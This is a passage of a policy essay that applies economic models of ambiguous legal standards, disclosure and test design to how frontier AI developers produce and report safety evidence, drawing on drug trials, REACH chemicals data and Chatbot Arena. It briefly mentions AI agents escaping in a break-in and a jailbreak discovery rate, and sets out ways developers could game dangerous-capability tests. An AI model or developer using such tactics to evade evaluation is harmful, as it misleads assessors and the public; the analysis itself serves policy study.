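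The difference probably arose because there was no penalty. In the Calfee-Craswell model, someone who faces no penalty would never wait, so the 58% who did must have had other motives, such as respect for the rule. The yellow light gave some of them an excuse to stop waiting even though the written rule hadn't changed, so this tests self-serving interpretation more than responses to an unknown required level. A company that wants to follow its own safety framework could be similarly tempted when a sentence in it can also be read in a way that suits the company.

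Experimental results are also mixed on whether larger penalties deter misconduct. Larger penalties raised reported income in the tax experiments. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015), participants decided whether to take from others, while third parties decided on uncertain evidence whether to punish them. Potential takers responded strongly to how likely they thought punishment was, but not to its size. The results may differ because Beck and colleagues' participants faced audits at a fixed rate, whereas Baumann and Friehe's had to guess whether another person would punish them.

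That other person may respond to the penalty too. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) argues, from a theoretical model and a laboratory experiment, that when the law is unclear, higher fines may deter less because people become less willing to punish. Baumann and Friehe, however, found that the size of the sanction did not change how often third parties punished. If the effect exists among professional assessors, raising *D* would lower the standard of evidence they apply, because an assessor might hesitate to reject a safety case when the rejection would cost the developer billions. All of these experiments involved individuals playing for small sums, so they are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size in a company.

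### What AI developers stand to lose

State fines for AI developers are small compared with the cost of good evidence. California, Illinois and New York all cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, and Illinois and New York allow up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer at the states' $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in almost $1.4 million a day. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the threshold for the top tier in the FRONTIER bill, takes in $1 million in under two hours.

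Suppose an uplift trial costs $5 million and delays a launch by 60 days, and each day of delay costs the developer $1 million (again, these are invented numbers). The trial then costs $65 million in total. A developer that cared only about a $3 million fine would skip the trial even if the law plainly required it and the fine were certain. In the model, *D* is smaller than the cost of meeting the bar, so clarifying the standard would not change the developer's decision. Fines for multiple violations can add up, but it would take more than twenty violations at the maximum rate to exceed the cost of the trial.

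Yet developers do run uplift trials. Anthropic ran them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet before any of these state laws existed, so fines can't have been the reason. The company may have wanted to know the answer, or worried about its reputation with customers and staff. Reputational losses belong in *D* too, and they may be much larger than the fines. The Illinois audits could add to them, since a developer must publish a summary of the auditor's findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois also ties the fine to the severity of the violation, which makes it more like a charge per unit of shortfall than a fixed sum.

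The calculation changes if someone can stop the launch. *D* is then the value of the launch, or of the time lost while the developer gathers more evidence. In the invented case above, a blocked launch would cost the developer $1 million a day, so after 65 days the trial would have been the cheaper choice. OpenAI's board committee can stop a launch. The model implies that when the required level of evidence is moderately uncertain, staff will bring such a reviewer more evidence than it turns out to need.

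The FRONTIER bill's effect on evidence therefore depends heavily on whether an unfavourable judgement from an IVO would keep a model off the market or only expose the developer to a fine. Fines on the scale of those in the state laws would give developers little financial reason to produce costly evidence, whereas a vague standard could lead them to produce a great deal of it if an IVO's judgement could block a release. Developers might not object to the vagueness. Baker and Raskolnikov show that a firm that needs advance approval from a cautious regulator can benefit from uncertainty about the standard. The regulator approves only clear cases, so the firm gains if the standard turns out to be very low and loses nothing extra if it is very high.

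### Liability after an incident

California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in shows that developers risk more than SB 53's capped fines. The state is seeking an injunction and civil penalties under other laws, and court-ordered changes to how a company trains and tests its models could cost far more than $1 million.

A developer deciding on its tests before an incident has to discount that loss by the chance that it will occur. If a lawsuit would cost $5 billion and the yearly chance of an incident that leads to one is 1 in 500, the expected loss is $10 million a year. That is more than the state fines but well below the $65 million trial. The discount is smaller for a developer that has already had an incident or watched a competitor have one. For such a company, the suit probably raises *D*.

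The court will also know what happened when it decides what OpenAI should have done. A judge who has read how the agents escaped may expect tests that few people would have thought of beforehand, and developers that anticipate this will expect a higher bar. In the worked example, with a standard deviation of 5, raising the mean bar from 10 to 15 raises the firm's evidence from 16.6 to 21.6. Raising it to 25 makes the firm give up, because meeting the bar would then cost more than the loss. Strict judgement in hindsight can therefore lead firms to produce more evidence or none, and raising *D* along with the bar makes them more likely to produce more.

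The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If courts measure developers against their own policies, a developer can lower the standard it must meet by promising less, which is cheaper than producing more evidence. Calfee and Craswell's model does not cover this case because it assumes that a firm cannot change the standard.

Uncertainty about how much OpenAI might have to pay should matter less than uncertainty about how much testing is required. Baker and Raskolnikov find that only the average sanction matters to a risk-neutral firm, so a wide range of possible awards has no effect of its own. The court's eventual reasoning about what testing would have been adequate could therefore influence other developers more than the size of any award.

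### Evidence as a single quantity

Calfee and Craswell measure conduct with one continuous variable, which works well for sparks or speed, but safety evidence comes in different kinds. A developer unsure how much evidence is required could produce more by running another twenty benchmarks instead of an uplift trial, and this might not help the assessor tell a safe model from a dangerous one. In Calfee and Craswell's model, extra evidence also never lowers the firm's chance of acceptance. A real trial can produce an unwelcome result, which would leave the developer further from a launch after paying for the trial.

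## Why cheap evidence can displace costly evidence

A developer that decides to produce more evidence must also choose which kind. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes how people make such choices when a job has several parts and only some are rewarded. It starts from a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while critics thought teachers would drill the basic skills the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

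In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and an employer pays for measured results. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task to maximize pay minus the cost of that effort. A task's value to the employer affects this choice only if the pay reflects it. If the cost depends only on total effort, higher pay for one task draws effort away from the others. This can happen without any dishonesty by the worker, although Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a state test.

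A developer producing safety evidence is in a similar position, with acceptance as its reward. Unlike the employer in the model, who can't measure some tasks well, an assessor can read a trial's results as easily as a benchmark score. But under an ambiguous standard, the developer doesn't know how much more the trial will count, so it has much the same reason as the teacher to put its effort into other evidence.

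### Benchmarks against a trial

Suppose approval of a model is worth $10 million to a developer (all numbers in this example are invented). A set of benchmarks costs $100,000, and assessors accept it 60% of the time. An uplift trial costs $5 million, and assessors accept it 90% of the time. The expected net value, *aV* − *c*, is $5.9 million for the benchmarks and $4.0 million for the trial, so the developer runs the benchmarks. The trial raises the chance of acceptance by 30 percentage points, which is worth $3 million, but it costs $4.9 million more than the benchmarks.

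| Case | Benchmarks ($ million) | Trial ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval worth $10 million | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Same, but assessors accept benchmarks only 10% of the time | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| Approval worth $1 billion | 599.9 | 895.0 |
| Same, but the trial's delay destroys 40% of the launch value | 599.9 | 535.0 |
| Same delay, and assessors accept benchmarks only 10% of the time | 99.9 | 535.0 |

If a rule cuts the acceptance rate for benchmarks to 10%, the developer chooses the trial instead, although the trial is no cheaper or more persuasive than before. In this example, any acceptance rate below 41% for the benchmarks would have the same effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this as one of two ways to encourage a task. An employer can reward the task or, as here, take away the reward for whatever competes with it.

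Approval is worth far more than $10 million to a leading developer. The trial is the better choice whenever approval is worth more than about $16 million, and if approval is worth $1 billion, the trial is better by almost $300 million. The price of a trial therefore can't explain why a rich developer would avoid one.

Delay can make the benchmarks the better choice again, for example if waiting for the trial destroys 40% of the launch value. At this scale the $5 million hardly matters, and losing about a third of the value is enough to change the choice. A loss that large is plausible, since a model that will be on sale for six months before its successor arrives loses a third of that time to a two-month trial.

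The risk of a bad result also reduces the trial's expected payoff. Suppose the delay destroys only 20% of the value, but there is also a 20% chance that the trial finds the model dangerous and stops the launch. The trial would still be worth more than the benchmarks if it had only one of these problems, but together they reduce its payoff to $571 million, which is less than the benchmarks bring in. Benchmarks can also produce bad results, but they do so early, and the developer may be able to keep a disappointing score private.

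This calculation treats a bad result purely as a loss, but a developer that would have to pay for a disaster also benefits from finding out that its model is dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model would cost the company $500 million, the benchmark route has an expected loss of $60 million, because there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous and a 60% chance that assessors let it through. That lowers the expected value of the benchmark route to about $540 million. If the trial reliably catches dangerous models, it is the better choice again.

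### What AI tests cost

The largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory suggests how long a developer would have to wait for results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The participants worked on stand-ins for the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The work took eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

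Four people in the group with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

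A trial can be expensive and still not settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer with this result could tell an assessor that a very large effect was unlikely, but a sceptical assessor could reply that a moderate one was still possible. If developers expect that reply, the worked example's 90% acceptance rate for trials is too high.

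The sessions total almost 24,000 participant-hours. At a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour, paying participants would cost about $600,000, before the cost of the laboratory, materials and staff. A finished set of benchmark questions needs only computing time, and staff can rerun it on every new version of a model. The trial is much more expensive, but it still costs very little compared with a billion-dollar launch.

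Time is harder to find. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last session. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out before the eight weeks were over, and participants received them partway through. If a developer had held back a model for this trial, competitors would have released newer ones in the meantime. Companies can share some of the burden, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, was one of the trial's two funders. But a shared trial covers several companies' models at once, so it is weaker evidence about any one of them.

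Benchmarks can be expensive too, especially in cybersecurity. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular test. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

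One frontier AI company dismissed Canal's concern, saying that its model could simply look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the money, but testers wouldn't know beforehand what flaws existed. If the model found nothing, they couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill or had looked at well-built software.

Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks, often through a single connection with usage limits that they share with other testers. They can't run an eight-week trial in that time, so they can only produce evidence from tests that fit within a few days.

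### Many similar tests

A developer might try to make up for weak tests by running many of them. How well this works depends on how much the tests' errors overlap. Take ten dangerous models, and suppose again that half of them pass any one benchmark, while only one in ten passes a trial. If the benchmarks' errors were independent, five of the ten models would pass one benchmark, 2.5 on average would pass both of two, and about 0.6 would pass all four of four. Four benchmarks would catch more dangerous models than the trial would, but they would also fail about a third of the safe ones.

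Now suppose that four of the ten are dangerous in a way that no set of questions measures, so they pass every benchmark. Each of the other six has a one-in-six chance of passing any given benchmark. On average, five dangerous models still pass one benchmark, 4.2 pass two, and four pass all twenty. The last nineteen benchmarks therefore catch one more dangerous model, while the trial alone would have caught nine of the ten. An assessor who sees twenty good scores may think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

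Biology benchmarks probably share mistakes of this kind. Hong and colleagues point out that LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test both use questions that experts wrote in technical language, and both set short tasks on a computer. Neither measures skill with laboratory equipment, or whether a novice would know what to ask and notice a wrong answer. A third benchmark built the same way wouldn't measure these things either.

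In this trial, however, the gaps seem to have made the models look more dangerous than they were. Models that beat experts on benchmarks gave novices little measurable help. A developer whose model scores very highly may therefore see a trial as in its own interest, because the benchmarks can no longer support a claim that the model lacks the ability. Benchmarks could instead understate the danger of a model with specialised tools built around it, which Hong and colleagues did not test.

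Benchmarks can also be enough by themselves. If a model can't answer basic biology questions even after serious efforts to elicit the answers, a trial would cause delay and add little evidence.

### Cancer drugs and waiting time

The best evidence that waiting time changes what companies do comes from cancer research. The maker of a cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer, which takes much longer when the patients would have survived for years anyway. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, compare two prostate cancer trials. A private company paid for the trial for advanced cancer, which took three years, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for the one for early cancer, which took 18.

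Budish and colleagues matched clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, sorted by type and stage of cancer. Groups with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials. This could be because companies were avoiding long trials, but the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), gives other possible reasons. Early cancers might be biologically harder to prevent, or demand might be greater for treatments of the deadliest ones.

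To separate these explanations, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas. For these blood cancers, regulators commonly accept a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement used in place of survival. The surrogate is based on blood cell counts and bone marrow. In their sample, 92% of approvals for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, against 53% for other cancers. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, or about 59% more after adjusting for the years of life lost to each cancer. Among blood cancers, the number of trials also did not fall as survival rose.

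Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. This suggests that blood cancers don't have more trials overall just because they are easier to study. Budish and colleagues estimate that shortening the wait by one year raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

This supports the part of the worked example in which delay matters more than money. It doesn't test the effect of ambiguity, because the drug companies were choosing which diseases to work on under a fairly settled standard. They also lose patent protection while a trial runs, which gives them a reason to hurry that AI developers mostly don't have.

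The blood counts are an example of cheap evidence that worked. Scientists and regulators regarded them as valid, and survival improved between 1973 and 2003 for both the milder and the deadlier blood cancers. Other surrogates have a worse record. *Outcomes, Interventions and Funding in Randomised Research Published in High-Impact Journals* cites a count of 23 cancer drugs that regulators approved on surrogates between 2008 and 2012 and that researchers later tested on firmer outcomes. Only five turned out to help patients live longer.

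Sponsors may also have more influence over results when trials measure surrogates. In drug trials that did so, *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* found that the odds ratio for a favourable outcome was 4.1 when a for-profit company paid for the trial and 1.7 when a non-profit did. Trials that measured clinical outcomes directly showed no such gap. The gap may arise because companies pick surrogates they expect their drug to improve, or because they study different kinds of drugs.

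Blood counts became accepted as evidence because they closely track survival. For an AI benchmark to be accepted in the same way, researchers would have to run trials on models with a range of scores and check that the scores predict how much the models help people. Hong and colleagues' trial made one such comparison, and the models' high scores poorly predicted how much they helped.

### Chemicals without the standard tests

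Chemical companies face a choice more like an AI developer's, because they choose between kinds of evidence for the same product. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with information about its hazards. Larger tonnages require more information. For each required item, the company can supply the standard test or an "adaptation". The most common adaptation is read-across, which predicts a substance's hazards from data on a similar one. Other adaptations include using a computer model, combining several weaker sources, and requesting a waiver by arguing that the test is unnecessary.

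ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2023), a report by the EU's chemicals agency, covers 12,439 substances. At the lowest tonnages, companies used adaptations for about 20% of the items and experiments for 25%. At the highest tonnages, where the law also requires long and demanding studies, they used adaptations for 59% and experiments for 33%. (Most of the remaining items were not mandatory.) Adaptations were still more common across all tonnages in the agency's June 2026 report, at 36.7% compared with 31.9% for experiments, according to a consultancy's summary, CIRS's *ECHA Releases Sixth REACH Report on Animal Testing Alternatives*.

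Companies may submit adaptations to avoid animal testing as well as to save money. EU law allows tests on vertebrate animals only as a last resort, so an adaptation is often the legally preferred option, and ECHA interprets the pattern this way. The quality of the adaptations is better evidence of companies' motives, since a company that was only trying to spare animals would still have to justify the substitute. ECHA has found that adaptations "often fail to comply with the legal requirements".

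German government scientists found the same problem in their own review. *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,814 registrations for substances above 1,000 tonnes a year. Depending on the hazard, between 12% and 61% of the entries fell short, often because the company had not properly justified a waiver or read-across. For substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020) found that an average of 24% fell short and another 31% were undecided. BfR, the German risk assessment institute, which did the work, reported that companies had departed from the standard tests for about 70% of the items it assessed. The German method differs from ECHA's official checks, and because so many entries were undecided, the true failure rates could be much higher.

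The United States has no equivalent list of required tests. Under its Toxic Substances Control Act, a company notifies the government of a new chemical and submits the data it already has, without first having to run a standard set of tests. Leaving out a toxicity test may therefore not break any rule.

When ECHA rejected weak adaptations in Europe, more of the costly studies appeared. Between 2019 and 2022, among substances in the 100 to 1,000 tonne band, the share with a standard study of harm to unborn offspring rose by up to 7.9 percentage points, and the share with a study of long-term repeated exposure rose by up to 6.6 points. ECHA thinks its checks and decisions are the likely cause, although better software for recognising studies accounts for some of the increase. The worked example predicts such an increase when assessors stop accepting the cheaper option.

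The regulator has fully supported replacing some animal tests with substitutes. In 2016 the EU made laboratory tests on cells or tissue the default for skin and eye irritation, and in 2017 for skin allergies. About 90% of the most recent studies of these hazards use such tests. Companies can still test on animals when the newer tests don't suit a substance, for instance because it dissolves poorly, or give inconclusive results. The newer tests have known limits and a fallback, which many of the rejected read-across arguments lacked.

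One dispute under REACH was about whether long-term tests on aquatic life were a standard requirement. Some companies had been waiving the tests, apparently believing that they needed them only if their own safety assessment called for them. In 2020 ECHA's Board of Appeal ruled that the tests were a standard requirement for substances above 100 tonnes. ECHA found fewer of these waivers among newly registered substances. This is weak evidence that clarifying the rule changed what companies submitted, because only 116 new substances were in the affected tonnage bands and some may have been registered before the ruling.

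## Private testing and selective reporting

A developer that runs a test in private can see the result before deciding whether to share it. An assessor who receives no uplift trial results may wonder whether the developer never ran a trial or ran one and disliked the result. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that hiding a bad result shouldn't work, because people will treat silence as bad news.

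*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell that he is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom expected the same of a regulated firm facing a regulator.

Suppose 100 developers each know their own model's safety score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every developer stayed silent, assessors would assume a score of 50, so any developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Once those developers published, assessors would assume that the silent ones averaged 25, so everyone above 25 would publish too. Economists call this process unravelling, and it would continue until only the developers with the very lowest scores had nothing to gain by publishing.

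### When silence has an innocent explanation

Unravelling works only if assessors know that there is a result to withhold. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that unravelling stops partway if some firms have no information, because firms with bad news can pass for uninformed ones.

Suppose 25 of the 100 developers have not run the test. The tested developers that score below 33 now stay silent. There are about 25 of them, and their average score is 17. The untested developers would average 50, so the average for the whole silent group is 33. A developer that scores 20 gains by staying silent because it is judged by that average. Even if only one developer in 100 hasn't run the test, the nine with the lowest scores still do better by staying silent.

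An ambiguous standard gives developers a wider range of innocent reasons for not reporting a result. If a rule plainly requires an uplift trial, a developer that submits none has either broken the rule or hidden the result. But if the rule calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations, as the EU's Code of Practice does, the developer can say, perhaps truthfully, that it thought a good benchmark was enough.

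People also seem less suspicious than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple experiment in which senders tended to disclose favourable information and withhold the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Professional assessors are probably warier than experimental subjects, but they get little such feedback because they seldom learn what a developer left out.

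### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that requiring firms to disclose whatever they find, the obvious remedy for selective reporting, may lead them to find out less. In their model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. More firms do so when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep a bad result private.

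Suppose a developer could launch an untested model for a hypothetical expected revenue of $100 million. A test has an 80% chance of a good result, which would raise revenue to $120 million, and a 20% chance of a bad result, which would stop the launch if disclosed. If the developer can hide a bad result and launch anyway, its expected revenue with testing is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 100, or $116 million, so it would pay up to $16 million for the test. If it must disclose the result, its expected revenue with testing falls to 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 0, or $96 million, so it would refuse even a free test. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms can lower their prices after bad news instead of losing the whole market, so a test is still worth something to them under a duty to disclose, but less than it would be without one. A developer that would have to pay for a disaster has another reason to test, which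 this calculation omits.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure reveals the bad news firms already have, while voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and therefore more good news. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) had more firmly favored requiring sellers to disclose, because voluntary disclosure gives them too much incentive to gather information. Shavell distinguishes information that raises the value of a thing from information that only provides foreknowledge. A safety test can raise a model's value if the developer uses the result to fix the model, which makes the loss of testing more serious.

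The cost of the test also matters. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) examined what happens when testing is free. A firm that is allowed to withhold results has no reason to skip a free test, so outsiders can assume that it has a result, and its silence becomes suspicious again. Public biology benchmarks cost a large developer almost nothing to run, so an assessor should worry more about a missing benchmark score than about a missing uplift trial, which the developer may have skipped for lack of time.

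Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that a government could avoid the problem by dictating every test, but regulators rarely know enough to do so. For example, American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

### Designing a test for a known bar

Even a developer that reports every result honestly can gain by choosing which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the full outcome to a judge. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if that probability reaches 50%. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation leads to conviction 60% of the time, because it incriminates every guilty defendant and three in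 seven innocent ones.

A developer can be in the same position as the prosecutor. Suppose 30 of every 100 models are safe, and the assessor approves any model that is at least 60% likely to be safe. With a perfect test, 30 models would be approved. The developer can get 50 approved by using a test that passes all 30 safe models and 20 of the 70 unsafe ones, because exactly 60% of the models that pass are safe. This test provides only as much certainty as the assessor requires, and the assessor approves all 50 models knowing how the test works and that 20 of them are unsafe.

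*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who pay for a test and can withhold the result. When these sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and a planner could get more information from the sellers by raising the certification standard.

### Designing a test for an unknown bar

A developer that doesn't know the assessor's threshold for approval has to judge each test against all the thresholds the assessor might have. Let *p* be the probability the assessor assigns to the model being safe after seeing the evidence, and let *F*(*p*) be the developer's estimate of the chance that *p* is high enough for approval. A developer that expects strict assessors might use *F*(*p*) = *p*², where half of assessors require more than 71% confidence. One that expects lenient assessors might use *F*(*p*) = √*p*, where half are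 satisfied with 25%.

| The assessor's bar | No test | Test that passes half of all models | Fully revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Unknown, *F* = *p*² | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Unknown, *F* = √*p* | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The entries are the developer's chances of approval. With strict assessors, an untested model with a 30% chance of being safe has a 9% chance of approval (0.3²). A fully revealing test raises the chance of approval to 30%, because every safe model is approved. With lenient assessors, the untested model has a 55% chance of approval, and a test that might expose it as unsafe can only lower that. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general rule is that the sender, here the developer, reveals everything when the payoff curve bends upwards, as *p*² does, and nothing when it bends downwards, as √*p* does.

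Some of this difference comes from how strict the assessors are, rather than from the developer's uncertainty about them. The strict assessors' bars average 67% and the lenient ones' average 33%. If the developer knew the bar was exactly 67%, it would choose a test that lets 15 of the 70 unsafe models pass, but when it expects strict assessors and is unsure of their bar, it chooses one that lets none pass. If it knew the bar was exactly 33%, it would need a test that catches at least 10 unsafe models, but when it expects lenient assessors and is unsure of their bar, it doesn't test at all. Ambiguity can therefore raise or lower the quality of tests, depending on the assessors a developer expects.

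Less uncertainty has a milder effect. If the bar is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 70%, the developer designs its test for 70% and lets about 13 unsafe models pass instead of 20. A slightly uncertain firm in Calfee and Craswell's model adds the same sort of safety margin.

These calculations treat tests as free and assume the developer can tune them exactly, which real developers can't do. They also assume the developer can't hide a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply their model to a lobbyist who funds research to sway a politician, and find that the lobbyist should pay for either a fully revealing study or none. Yet industry-funded studies often favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that politicians may not be fully rational, that the payoffs may differ from those in their example, or that lobbyists may be unable to commit to not interfering with the results.

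### Running a test until it passes

A developer that can hide results can get an unsafe model through even a strong test by repeating the test and reporting only a pass. If the model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, its chance of passing at least once in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even a few tries raise the chance of a false positive. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* gives the example of researchers who relate four different measures to one outcome and so have an 18.5% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level.

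A pass is weaker evidence of safety when the developer may have repeated the test and reported only the pass. Suppose that, of the 100 models above, all 30 safe ones pass the strong test and each of the 70 unsafe ones has the 5% chance of passing on each run. After one run, about 90% of the models that pass are safe. After 20 runs with only a pass reported, about 45 unsafe models have also passed, and the safe share falls to 40%. An assessor who requires a 60% chance that a model is safe should stop accepting a pass once the developer has had seven tries, but the assessor usually sees only one pass and cannot tell how many tries there were.

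Running the same questions on the same model again would not give independent results, so 64% is too high for simple reruns. Changing the prompts, model version, scoring or outside assessor comes closer to an independent test. Selective reporting can happen without bad faith, because staff who see an alarming result may reasonably suspect a fault in the test, fix something and run it again, and they are less likely to look for faults when the result is reassuring.

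### Unreported results in drug trials

Drug companies have a lot to gain from hiding failed trials. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) looked for signs of this in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. It compared the main results of phase II trials, which are usually small, with those of the larger phase III trials that regulators rely on for approval.

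Adda and colleagues found no spike in results just past the 5% threshold for statistical significance, as there would have been if companies had been nudging borderline results over it. Earlier research had found such spikes in academic journals. In phase III trials by smaller companies, they did find a lasting jump in the number of results at the threshold, which suggests that some of those companies left out results that fell short. They found no statistically significant jump for the ten largest companies.

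The share of companies' results that were statistically significant also rose, from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III. For universities, government agencies and other non-industry sponsors, it stayed at about 35%. The rise could reflect concealment, but it could also occur because companies abandon drugs that do badly in phase II, which saves money and spares patients a pointless trial. Adda and colleagues matched trials of the same drug across the two phases to measure how much of the rise these decisions explained. For the ten largest companies, accounting for them reduced the gap between phases from 21.9 percentage points to 3.4, and the remainder could easily be chance. For smaller companies, they explained only part of a 25.8-point gap. This may be because small companies depend more on each drug and have less reputation to lose.

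The 5% line is a clear standard, so these results can't show the effect of an ambiguous one. They do show that a high success rate is poor evidence of hiding unfavorable results. An AI developer that drops its worst prototypes early, for good reason, will also report better final results.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The best evidence of private testing in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that measures users' preferences rather than safety. Users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. The site's operator, then called LMArena, let companies enter unreleased models under code names and ranked only those they later released.

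In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted the private models in a sample of these contests collected between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. A company that enters many variants and publishes the best will tend to overstate that model's quality, because the top score is usually due partly to luck.

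In a small experiment to measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their simulations are less reliable than this experiment, and they report the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its operator.

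The operator, now called Arena, replied that the simulations used an arbitrary spread of scores. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks to zero as new users vote. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company. Finally, it said that the two identical copies had scored within the margin of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that keeps the higher of two scores benefits from differences within the margin of error.

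The more the variants differ in quality, the less of the winner's lead is luck. If a company entered 27 identical copies of a model, each with a margin of error of 20 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. If the variants' true quality varied twice as much as the luck did, about four fifths of the winner's lead would be real. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, and for a product launch it often is. Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' final scores, so they don't know whether Meta released its highest scorer.

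Meta also took advantage of an unclear rule. It entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to please human voters, not the version the public could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operator said that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers". It added the public version to the site and promised clearer rules.

In reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena also planned to state publicly that any company may test several variants. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes. Arena did not adopt the researchers' proposal to publish every private score. Entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* from late April to October 2026 list no limit on private testing, though Arena may announce such changes elsewhere.

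### The same choices in safety tests

A company wants a high score on a leaderboard but a low one on a test of dangerous abilities. Most of the choices that would help it get a low score are ordinary decisions that someone has to make, and few standards specify them.

Developers choose how much effort to put into elicitation. A model that solves a hacking task on 5% of its attempts scores 5% if testers allow one attempt, and 64% if they allow 20 and count the task as solved when any attempt succeeds. An attacker can usually try many times, so the second number is often the better guide to the danger. But both are accurate, and a developer could defend reporting either under a rule that doesn't specify the number of attempts.

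Developers also choose which version of the model to test. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and an early one may lack abilities that the released model has. Testing an early checkpoint is sensible when the results will guide further training, but it is misleading to report those results as though they described the released model.

Testers have similar discretion in scoring. They have to decide whether a half-correct recipe for a pathogen counts as a failure and whether a refusal counts as inability. If they decide after seeing the model's answers, they can pick the rules that give the more reassuring score.

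The stopping point may be the easiest choice to abuse. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns that researchers who keep collecting data until a result is significant will get false positives more than 5% of the time. A developer searching for flaws is tempted to stop early instead. The outside testers of GPT-5.3-Codex found a universal jailbreak about every 229 hours on average. At that rate, a developer that stopped after 50 hours would have had about an 80% chance of finding none.

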